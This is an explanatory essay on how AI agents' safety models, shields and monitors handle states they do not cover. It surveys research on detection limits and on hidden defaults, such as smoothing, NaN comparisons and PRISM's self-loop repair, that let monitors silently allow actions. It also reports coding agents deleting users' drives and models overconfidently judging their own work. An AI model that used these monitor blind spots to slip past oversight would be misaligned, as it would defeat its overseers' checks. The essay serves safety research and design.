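# What an AI agent should do in states its safety model does not cover

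## What does it mean for a safety model not to cover a state?

A safety model is a verified or learned model that estimates how likely an action in a given state is to lead to an unsafe state. Engineers attach safety models to agents, which are systems that choose their own actions, such as robots, self-driving cars and software that runs commands on someone's computer. The agent proposes an action, the safety model estimates the probability of harm, and another component allows or blocks the action. This process is reliable only when the model's data or proof supports the estimate. Eventually the agent reaches an *uncovered* state, which is one where the safety model has either no estimate or an unsupported one.

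### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a function P that gives the probability of moving from one state to another under a given action, and a function R that gives the reward for the move. A state describes the parts of the situation that affect what happens next. For a robot on a grid, it may be just the cell where the robot stands; for a software agent, it might include the files on the disk and the user's request. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or assigning probabilities to actions, based on the present state or the whole history so far.

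Designers then mark some states as unsafe, such as a collision or a step into lava. For a state s and an action a, the safety model returns

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. V depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, so somebody has to fix that too. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define a version of V that supposes the safest possible behaviour from then on. A low number then means that a safe continuation exists, which is no promise that the agent will take it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead learn from recordings how an agent in fact behaves, and compute the probability that it stays safe if it carries on like that.

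A shield compares each action's risk with a threshold and blocks or replaces the action if its risk is too high. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield computes the risk of every state-action pair in advance and gives the agent a yes/no mask over its actions. The paper uses thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a slippery grid beside lava. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows any action after which the agent can still stay safe for a fixed number of steps with high enough probability. Even a shield with accurate risk estimates needs a rule for states where no action passes, and in that case this one allows the actions within a small margin of the safest.

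A monitor watches the agent as it runs and warns, pauses or stops it. ProbGuard, a monitor built by Wang and colleagues, works with agents based on large language models. In their running example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the agent plans to walk out, ProbGuard computes a 0.86 probability of staying safe, which is below the required 0.9, so it adds a warning to the language model's input.

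Shields are somewhat overcautious even when the model is perfect. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the total probability of harm under a limit and allow every policy that respects the limit. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and one action on each side is fatal. An agent that would take the fatal action on only one side, whether left or right, stays within a limit of 0.5, but an agent that would take it on both sides is certain to fail. The shield has data from only one run, so it cannot distinguish these agents.

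All of this holds "within the assumed model", as Heck and colleagues put it. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mismatch between the model and the real system can weaken or void the guarantees, and that some mismatch is close to inevitable because experts overlook things and learned models contain statistical noise.

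### Four ways to be uncovered

A safety model usually returns a number for a state it does not cover, just as it does for any other state, with no error message to show that the number has no basis.

A safety model can fail to cover a state because the agent has visited it too few times. Brorholt and colleagues count how often the agent has tried each action in each state and estimate the transition probabilities from the counts. Their simplest estimator adds a constant to every count so that unseen outcomes keep some probability, and ProbGuard uses a similar method. If an action has two possible outcomes in a state, both formulas give each outcome a probability of one half when the agent has never tried the action there, and also when it has tried it ten thousand times with an even split. A shield that receives only the estimate therefore treats the two cases the same. Hamel-De le Court,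 Badings and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such single-number estimates compromise a shield's safety guarantee.

It is also normal to have too little data. Wang and colleagues learned each of their models from 30 recordings. By their own analysis, certifying an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 recordings in the driving tests, and between 530 and about 100,000 in the household ones. They deliberately used fewer to see whether the monitor would still be useful. It did give early warnings, but without the certified limit on its error.

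**Merged states.** There are too many real situations to list, so a safety model usually works on an abstraction. ProbGuard reduces a situation to the answers to a few yes/no questions: is the stove on, is the agent in the kitchen, has it been away too long? A pot of water and a pan of hot oil give the same answers, so the model treats them as the same state. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95 of 100 recordings involved water, with a 1% risk of fire, and five involved oil, with a 40% risk. The model would estimate the risk at about 3% for both. An agent with oil on the stove would then pass a 5% limit even though its actual risk is eight times that. More recordings in the same proportions would make the 3% estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too coarse an abstraction can bias the risk estimates, and that their statistical guarantee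 does not cover this bias.

**Broken assumptions.** A proof establishes that something holds if certain assumptions do. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of binary search, which finds an item correctly only if the list is sorted. If the list is unsorted, the proof is still valid but doesn't guarantee a correct result. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a compression program that came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. More than 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it, one in an unverified file parser and the other in the underlying runtime software, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

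An agent's safety model makes assumptions about the world. Kurečka and colleagues describe a corridor in which the model assumes that a step in either direction succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A wind blowing to the right then raises the probability to 0.95 for steps to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for steps to the left. The model still includes every cell of the corridor, but nothing proved from it about the walk is guaranteed to hold any longer. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that none of the earlier methods it reviewed offered a formal guarantee once the environment broke the modelling assumptions.

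How much of a safety guarantee is lost depends on what its proof assumed. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, build shields that require a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how probable they are. Such a shield's guarantee would still hold if wind changed only the transition probabilities, but not if a trapdoor were missing from the model.

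Sometimes a safety model does not cover a state because it has no way to represent something in it. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, far from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as standing still. It also discarded the record of her movement each time her classification changed. The system did not predict that she would be squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

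Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That slightly overstates the gap, since the software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it steadily classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian. The system had classes for pedestrians and bicycles but none for a person walking a bicycle across the road, and its catch-all class carried an assumption that was wrong for her. Other factors also contributed to the crash, including an operator who was looking down and a built-in one-second delay before emergency braking.

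Economists and logicians call this condition *unawareness*. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) defines it as a decision maker's inability to describe an event in terms of the states they have in mind. This differs from giving the event probability zero. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), anyone aware of an event is also aware of its opposite. A driver who is sure that nobody will cross the road has therefore considered whether someone might, which an unaware driver has not done.

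Halpern and colleagues model a decision maker who starts out knowing only some of the states and actions. They find unknown states fairly harmless, because an agent that reaches one can try its actions and learn. The standard method they build on temporarily gives untried actions the highest possible reward so that the agent will try them. This is sensible in a video game, but it is a bad rule when a single untried action could destroy the agent or kill someone.

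One state can be uncovered in several of these ways at once. For example, the class "other" merged many different things because the system had no names for them. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More data helps with rarely visited states but does little for merged ones. Visit counts are the most obvious warning sign, but they would not have revealed the problem in the windy corridor.

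### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call uncertainty *risk* when the probabilities are known and *ambiguity* when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain the difference with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A bet on red involves risk because it wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black involves ambiguity because its probability of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Most people prefer to bet on red, although 1/3 is also the middle of the range for black. Many writers credit the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, but according to Machina and Siniscalchi, he expected people to estimate a probability even where no objective one existed. Ambiguity can change what a shield does.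 Brorholt and colleagues consider an action whose probability of harm lies between 10% and 30%, under a limit of 20%. A shield that uses the upper end of the range blocks the action, and one that uses the lower end allows it. The economist George Shackle was concerned with a deeper ignorance, about which alternatives exist at all, and a safety model that cannot represent a state is closer to that.

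### An example: the full disk

A user asks a software agent to free some disk space. The agent's safety model has learned from many earlier clean-ups of temporary files, old logs and the like. This time the agent finds a large directory of a kind that appears nowhere in those records. It may be leftover junk, or it may hold the only copy of something that the user needs. The agent can delete the directory at once, archive it first (which frees less space but keeps the contents), or stop. In arbitrary units, the outcomes are worth:

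| Action | If deletion would be harmless | If deletion would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −100 |
| Archive first | 4 | 4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The probability that deletion would do harm is between 0 and 0.1, and the agent has no reason to favor any figure in that range. A shield with a limit of 0.05 could not determine whether deletion is within the limit, as with the 10% to 30% action above. The example leaves out that, in practice, archiving can go wrong and stopping can have drawbacks.

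The −100 in the table is plausible. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) relays a user's report that Google's coding agent wiped a whole drive while clearing a project's cache. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 deleted files unexpectedly, most often when it tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. In most of those cases, the model had full access to the machine and no sandbox (a walled-off area to work in). Sottiaux describes a mistake rather than an encounter with an unfamiliar kind of directory, but the loss is the same as the one in the table.

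The agent could assume the worst about the directory and act as if the probability of harm were 0.1. It could instead apply another decision rule for unknown probabilities, such as one that also gives weight to the favourable end of the range. It could switch to a fallback policy, if its designers supplied one. This is a simpler behaviour that they trust, such as moving files but never deleting them. The agent could also decline to act and report that the disk is still full. It could ask the user, who may know the answer immediately but may not be available. Or it could explore carefully, for instance by opening a few of the files, before doing anything it cannot undo.

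## How can an agent tell that a state is uncovered?

Most of these responses depend on detecting that a state is uncovered. The disk-cleaning agent can treat the strange directory differently only if something detects that it is strange. A detector computes a score for the state and compares it with a threshold. It can miss an uncovered state or raise a false alarm over one that the safety model covers.

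### Visit counts

The simplest score is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. After n independent tries without harm, the agent can rule out with 95% confidence only risks above about 3/n. It therefore needs about 300 harmless tries to show that an action meets a risk limit of 0.01.

Thresholds used in proofs can be far higher. RMAX, the learning algorithm that Halpern and colleagues extend, treats an action in a state as known once the agent has tried it at least (4·N·T·R/ε)³ times, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps before a good policy's value shows, R is the largest reward, and ε is the tolerated shortfall in average reward. With ten states, ten steps, rewards up to 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, that comes to 64 billion tries. The formula is a worst-case bound for the proof and would be useless as an operating threshold.

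Counting also fails when states rarely repeat. A robot that measures its position to the millimetre hardly ever visits the same state twice, so nearly every count is zero. Merging similar states raises the counts but hides differences, as with the water and the oil on the stove. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns recordings of software agents into state diagrams. For a coding agent called SWE-agent, merging all the moments that follow the same kind of action gave 25 states. A standard algorithm that merges less still had 59,510 states when it reached its two-minute limit. That larger diagram predicted the agent's next step worse than plain action frequencies did, because most of its states had too few visits. Even for the small diagram, it takes about 693 recordings to see all 51 transitions with 95% confidence if the rarest one occurs in 1%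 of runs.

### Distance to the nearest known state

If states have coordinates, a detector can measure how far a new state s lies from the closest known one,

d(s) = min over known states sᵢ of ‖s − sᵢ‖,

and flag s when d(s) exceeds a threshold. (One algorithm, described later, asks for help beyond a threshold of this kind.) Suppose an agent meets 1,000 states, of which the safety model covers 980. The invented figures below show what different thresholds would do.

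| Threshold | False alarms (of 980) | Missed cases (of 20) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280 | 2 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 80 | 5 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 5 | 14 | 55% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 catches five more uncovered states and adds 60 false alarms, or 12 for each extra state caught. Lowering it further to 0.5 catches three more and adds 200 false alarms, or about 67 for each. The best of these thresholds therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, as well as on the distances. It is 1.5 if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, and 0.5 if a miss is as bad as a hundred.

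Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector in the table has an AUROC of about 0.89, but at a threshold of 1.0 five alarms in six are false because uncovered states are rare.

Distance also depends on what one measures. The directory names "cache-old" and "thesis-old" differ by only a few characters, though the thesis is probably worth much more than the cache. A huge log file may be far from everything the agent has seen, even if it is worthless.

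### Disagreement and likelihood

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The score is the spread of their answers. Suppose five models estimate the risk of deleting a directory at 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.40. The average is 0.12, but the forty-fold gap between the lowest and highest estimates is more useful, because the models converge on the same answer where data are plentiful and can disagree where data are thin.

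Models can also agree about a state that none of them covers, because models with the same training data and design tend to extrapolate in the same way. Five models given the same yes/no questions about the stove, for example, would all put the risk of fire near 3%. Even models from different companies can agree and be wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 forecast whether coding agents built on them would solve each of 100 hard programming tasks. The three gave the same yes-or-no forecast on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the prompt told the models to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of those shared forecasts were right.

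Likelihood detectors instead fit a probability distribution to the training data and flag anything that is improbable under it. For a run of T actions, a common score is the average surprise, −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ), where qₜ is the state before action aₜ. Cho and colleagues also tried a cruder score, the share of a run's steps that their state diagram allows. This score perfectly separated runs of different benchmarks, with an AUROC of 1.000 on every pair, but it was no better than chance at predicting which runs would fail.

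Surprise alone is a poor sign of failure because failing agents mostly take familiar steps. In 44% of SWE-agent's failures, the agent was stuck, typically repeating a loop of edits. Such a run can even look more probable than a good one. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, although it would occur only about once in 38,000 attempts. Cho and colleagues did much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.94, by training a classifier on surprise together with features such as message length and error rate. But the classifier needed runs already labelled as successes or failures, and no such labels exist for a new kind of failure.

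### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold for any of these scores with a statistical guarantee. The designer sets aside n covered states for calibration, computes their scores, and puts the threshold q at the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the tolerated rate of false alarms. For a new covered state,

P(score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration states and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. The proof assumes that the 99 calibration scores and the new score are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls among the lowest 95 with probability at least 0.95. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

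The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so even a detector that ignored the state and returned random numbers would satisfy it. It also stops holding when conditions change, since states from a new kind of situation are not exchangeable with the calibration states.

An agent's data can violate a method's statistical assumptions even in familiar conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty methods often assume independent, identically distributed data, which agents acting over many steps generally do not produce. The steps of a run also fail exchangeability, the weaker condition that every ordering of the data is equally likely, because an agent is more likely to look for a file before deleting it than after. One fix is to calibrate on whole runs, using the highest score from each. This works if new tasks arrive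 in the same way as the old ones, but it needs many runs. With the 30 recordings used for each ProbGuard model, the lowest false-alarm rate it could guarantee would be 1 in 31.

### A language model's own uncertainty

If the agent is built on a language model, another signal is how confident the model says it is, or how much its answers differ when it is sampled several times. Taking ten samples at each step of a 50-step run requires 500 calls to the model. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, rules out sampling for this reason, and rules out methods based on the model's internal probabilities because most commercial services do not expose them. The remaining option is to ask the model how confident it is.

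Most experiments test whether an agent's stated confidence predicts failure at a task. Failure doesn't correspond exactly to lack of coverage, since an agent can fail in a covered state or succeed by luck in an uncovered one. But uncovered states cause some failures, so a signal that can't predict failure is unlikely to identify those states.

In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, models that reviewed finished patches were far too confident:

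| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROCs are a more serious problem than the overconfidence, which would be easy to correct by scaling every estimate down. They mean that the models gave good and bad patches much the same score. The bug-hunting prompt reduced GPT's average calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual success) from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence about equally on good and bad patches. Rescaling the original estimates cut the error to 0.01 without any bug hunting. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered confidence more on the bad patches, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Asking the models for their confidence partway through a run did not help much either, because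 confidence usually fell as the work went on, by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

Newer, more capable models are not always better calibrated. Lin and colleagues gave 300 trivia questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to the older, smaller Qwen2.5-32B, both working as search agents. Gemini answered more of them correctly (72% against 66%) but had about twice the calibration error. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.25 early in a run and by 0.61 late in one, though the late figure rests on only 13 readings. Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. Stated confidence ranked Gemini's runs better than the baseline did, but the step count was more informative for another model on a set of simulated household tasks.

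An agent's own estimate of its uncertainty also can't replace measuring how much its answers vary over repeated runs. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read one analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the actual repeats, and only 0.18 when the data contained no real effect.

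A single confidence figure also doesn't show whether an agent is unsure because the action is difficult or because the request is vague. Matsnev asked models for a separate number for each and tested them on household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. Averaged over five models, this raised F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, by 73% compared with a single figure. So prompting can help when the request is missing details, because the model can read the request.

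Another approach uses the agent's reasoning rather than its stated confidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin tracked how an agent's reasoning shifts between general plans and fine detail. A classifier trained on the pattern of these shifts predicted SWE-agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89. The method gave negative results on a set of hard science questions and on the reasoning of one smaller model, so it would need testing on each new kind of agent.

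### A monitor that chose no better than chance

Any monitor that makes an agent abstain will reduce the number of wrong answers, even if it chooses when to abstain at random. A fair test therefore compares the monitor with abstaining at random equally often. If an agent errs on a fraction e of tasks and abstains at random on a fraction a, it gives wrong answers on a fraction e(1 − a) of all tasks.

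Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a study first posted in April 2026 and since revised, applied this test to a rule-based monitor. The monitor made the agent abstain after its second tool error, or if its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 300 tasks each, three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) gave these results:

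| Model | Abstained | Wrong, no monitor | Wrong, with monitor | Wrong, random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the answers the monitor let through were right only 30% of the time, compared with 45% without a monitor. Earlier versions of the paper said the monitor reduced errors on every model that used tools, but Gurram withdrew that claim because the apparent benefit came from the large number of abstentions.

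The figures for the open-weight models depend on a crude text-matching test of correctness, which the same paper shows to be unreliable. Fuller records for GPT-4o-mini let Gurram rescore its runs against what the tools should have returned. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks, and the unmonitored agent had got 100 of them wrong. The same number of tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong ones. Variation between runs may explain some of the shortfall, but the result is certainly no evidence that the monitor can identify tasks the agent gets wrong.

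Part of the explanation is that the number check mistook list numbering and pieces of dates for invented figures. A more general weakness appeared when Gurram secretly changed one detail of an agent's request to a tool, for instance by replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The tool returned a valid report for the wrong city, and the error rule fired no more often than usual. The models were small or old and the tools were simulated, so a better monitor might well beat chance. But a detector that relies on error messages will miss any uncovered state that doesn't produce one.

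### Why no detector works for every shift

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as *out-of-distribution detection*: telling inputs like the training data from inputs of some other kind. The learner sees only familiar data. When it is deployed, a fraction α of its inputs comes from an unfamiliar source, and the error rate of a detection rule h is

R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

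where R_in is the rate of false alarms and R_out the rate of misses. Detection is *learnable* over a range of possible sources if some algorithm gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error, given enough data, whichever source it faces. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that this is impossible if the range includes every source.

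One obstacle is that the same state can appear in both familiar and unfamiliar data. Suppose a state makes up the same share of each. A detector makes fewer mistakes by letting that state pass if 10% of the cases it meets are unfamiliar, and by flagging it if 90% are. The training data don't show what that percentage will be, so collecting more of them does not help.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable for rules of limited complexity even when the two kinds of data never overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar state could lie in any of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable without the limit on complexity, even if the amount of data needed is allowed to differ from case to case. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang,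 Li and colleagues, 2024) gives similar impossibility results for detectors judged by AUROC.

Detection becomes learnable under some assumptions about where unfamiliar states can be. If they all lie farther than a known distance τ from anything the familiar source can produce, the general method of Garov and Chaudhuri reduces to the nearest-neighbour rule described earlier, with its threshold at τ. This rule never misses an unfamiliar state, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as data accumulate. Detection is also learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the probability density of at least one of them can change. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks often have properties like these. The perfect separation of one agent benchmark from another fits that explanation.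 The distance example has no such gap between known and uncovered states, because two of its uncovered states lie within 0.5 of known ones.

Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". A designer can run several detectors and flag a state if any of them fires, but this produces more false alarms. Five detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of covered states could together flag as many as 25% of them. The combination would still miss any kind of novelty that none of the detectors can register.

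### States the agent cannot represent

A detector works on some description of the situation. If two situations have the same description, every score computed from it is the same for both. For example, if a pan of oil and a pot of water have the same description, they get the same visit count and likelihood, and the distance between them is zero. A detector that reads the camera image directly might tell them apart, but the image is also a description, and it leaves out things such as smell and temperature.

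Halpern and colleagues study what an agent can do if it at least knows that it may be missing something. They focus mainly on unknown actions. If nobody has told the disk agent that it can archive files, for example, archiving might be the safe action it is missing. They give the agent an *explore* action and a function D(j, t), the probability of discovering an action on the t-th try when j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier tries have failed.

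In their simplest example there is one state, one known action and one better action still to find, and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability that t tries all fail is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) ··· (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is always more than one half. However long the agent searches, it is more likely than not to miss the better action, even though it knows that the action exists and what it is worth.

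Whether an agent can learn to behave near-optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + ···. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment consistent with what the agent knows. If the sum is infinite, the URMAX algorithm eventually achieves near-optimal behaviour, though it may take exponentially long. URMAX also limits how many times it tries to discover something new in each state. For example, with ten states, a 10% chance of discovery on every try and an overall error tolerance of 5%, it stops looking in a state after 67 failed tries.

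This depends on knowing D, which someone would have to guess for a real agent. It also depends on exploration being harmless, since the explore action in the model never changes the state. An agent that does not suspect it is missing anything has no reason to explore. Halpern and colleagues set that case aside because such an agent just chooses among the actions it knows.

The agent in their model at least recognises a new state when it reaches one. The Uber car's software never did, because it kept assigning the woman to its existing classes.

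## What happens if nobody has chosen a default?

When no detector flags an uncovered state, the agent's next action still either goes ahead or does not. Every safety system therefore has a default for uncovered states, even if its designers never thought about one. In that case, the default depends on details such as the formula for estimating probabilities or how the program handles a missing entry.

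ProbGuard, the monitor for language-model agents described earlier, makes a good example because Wang and colleagues, who first called it Pro2Guard, published its algorithm.

### How ProbGuard estimates risk

ProbGuard reduces situations to yes/no answers, a technique called predicate abstraction. In one household example, the two questions are whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. These give four abstract states, and the state where both answers are yes is unsafe.

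ProbGuard then counts how often the recordings move from one abstract state to another. The counts give a Markov chain, which resembles an MDP without the choice of action, since it describes what the agent tends to do. The obvious estimate of a transition's probability is its share of all recorded moves out of the state. To keep unseen transitions from getting probability zero, ProbGuard adds a constant to the counts, a method called *Laplace smoothing*:

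P(j | i) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i · α).

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of moves out of i, k_i is the number of valid successors of i, and α is 1. The designer writes a rule defining which transitions are valid, and the rest keep probability zero. For example, the designer might rule out a single step in which the fork goes in and the microwave starts.

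Suppose a state has three valid successors, and the recordings contain seven transitions out of it: five to the first successor, two to the second and none to the third. The smoothed probabilities are 6/10, 3/10 and 1/10.

Finally, a program called PRISM calculates P_safe, the probability that the chain, starting from the current state, never reaches an unsafe one. ProbGuard intervenes if P_safe < θ. With θ = 0.9, it tolerates up to a 10% chance of reaching an unsafe state.

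### A state that no recording contains

What follows is derived from the published algorithm, and is not behaviour that Wang and colleagues report. If the recordings never visited state i, then n_i and every n_ij are zero, and the formula becomes

P(j | i) = α / (k_i · α) = 1 / k_i.

The constant cancels, so changing α makes no difference. Each valid successor gets the same probability. If one successor is unsafe and the others are safe states where the task ends, the estimated risk is 1/k_i:

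| Valid successors | Estimated risk | With θ = 0.7 | With θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Intervene | Intervene |
| 4 | 0.25 | Allow | Intervene |
| 20 | 0.05 | Allow | Allow |

None of these rows includes evidence about the state, so the estimate depends only on how finely the designer divided the possible outcomes. A designer who starts with one unsafe and three safe outcomes, then splits the three safe ones into 19, lowers the estimated risk from 0.25 to 0.05 without learning anything new. A state with four valid successors would need 16 recorded visits, all harmless, to reach the same 0.05.

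The default can also be very cautious. If the agent can stay where it is, one of the four successors is the state itself, and the risk r satisfies r = 1/4 + r/4, so r = 1/3. If the only valid moves are to stay or to enter the unsafe state, the risk is 1, because P_safe covers an unlimited future and the chain eventually leaves the state.

All this assumes that the model contains the unseen state, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. Its text defines the model's states as every combination of answers, while its algorithm keeps only the combinations that occur in the recordings. If the algorithm is right, a model learned from recordings without harm has no unsafe state, so P_safe is 1 everywhere. Wang and colleagues would seldom have met this problem, because their household agent behaved unsafely in about 41% of runs without a monitor. But if an agent does harm in 1% of runs,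 30 recordings have a 74% chance of containing no harm.

If the safety model includes only observed states, the monitor has nothing to look up when the agent reaches a new one. The program might crash, return a preset value such as 0 or 1, or return NaN ("not a number"), the standard code for an undefined numerical result. Comparisons such as < and ≥ are always false when one side is NaN, so the test "intervene if P_safe < θ" would let the agent continue. The test "allow only if P_safe ≥ θ" would stop the agent, even though the two tests are equivalent for every ordinary number.

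### An empty row

For their driving tests, Wang and colleagues used plain frequencies, n_ij / n_i, instead of smoothing. A car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of its control cycles, so a guarantee under smoothing would need an impractical amount of data.

Plain frequencies are undefined for a state that the recordings never leave, because n_i is zero. This can happen even for a state that the recordings reach, for example if a recording ends just as the car enters an unusual junction. If the software fills the undefined entries with zeros, the state's row in the table of transition probabilities is all zeros, so the model has no transitions out of it.

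According to PRISM's manual page *Loading And Building A Model*, PRISM by default "fixes" such a state by adding a transition from the state to itself, and logs a warning. The chain then stays at the junction forever and never reaches an unsafe state, so P_safe is 1 and the monitor allows the car to continue at any threshold. If the user has turned this repair off, PRISM reports an error instead, and the outcome depends on how the surrounding program handles errors.

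A programmer who wrote the calculation by hand could conclude from the same row of zeros that a state has no risk or that harm is certain. The risk in a state is the sum of its successors' risks, weighted by the transition probabilities, so if every weight is 0, the risk is 0. But P_safe follows the same kind of equation, so computing it directly also gives 0, which means certain harm.

Learning while the agent works shortens the time without data, but it can introduce a hidden default of treating new actions as safe. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that updates an MDP of the agent's behaviour from observed frequencies as the agent runs. If the agent uses a new tool once without harm, the observed frequency of harm is 0 out of 1, and a monitor that takes this frequency as the risk will treat the tool as harmless. At 95% confidence, however, one harmless use rules out only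 risks above 95%.

### Classifiers, lists, planners and timeouts

A neural risk classifier returns a number for any input of the right format. One example is hxz-sec's *ProbGuard 0.6b*, an unrelated model with the same name, which reads a language model's word probabilities as it writes and predicts whether the text will become unsafe. One might hope that such estimates drift towards 0.5 on strange inputs, but they needn't. Suppose a very simple classifier has learned that older files are safer to delete, with

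risk = 1 / (1 + e^(age − 2)),

where age is in months and the oldest file in the training data was four months old. The risk for that file is 0.12. For a year-old file, which might be someone's tax records, the formula gives about 1 in 22,000. Here the estimate gets more confident the further the input is from the data.

The default is easier to see in rule-based monitors. A *blocklist* permits anything it doesn't list, while an *allowlist* blocks anything it doesn't list. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) tests an agent that repairs faults in a computer system and sends reports about them. The monitor for these reports combines an allowlist of destinations with a blocklist whose only entry is a string that marks a secret key. It therefore blocks even a harmless report to an unlisted address, but passes a report to a listed address that contains a password in some other format.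 Ferrando intended the string as a stand-in for a proper content rule.

Ferrando ran scripted sequences with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each of the two monitors permitted whatever its own rules did not cover. On its own, the report monitor let through two unsafe requests because it had no information about whether anyone had approved the repairs. When the second monitor, which tracked approvals, ran alone, it let through a report to an unapproved address and a secret that an earlier step had wrongly labelled as harmless. Together, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed all 28 safe ones.

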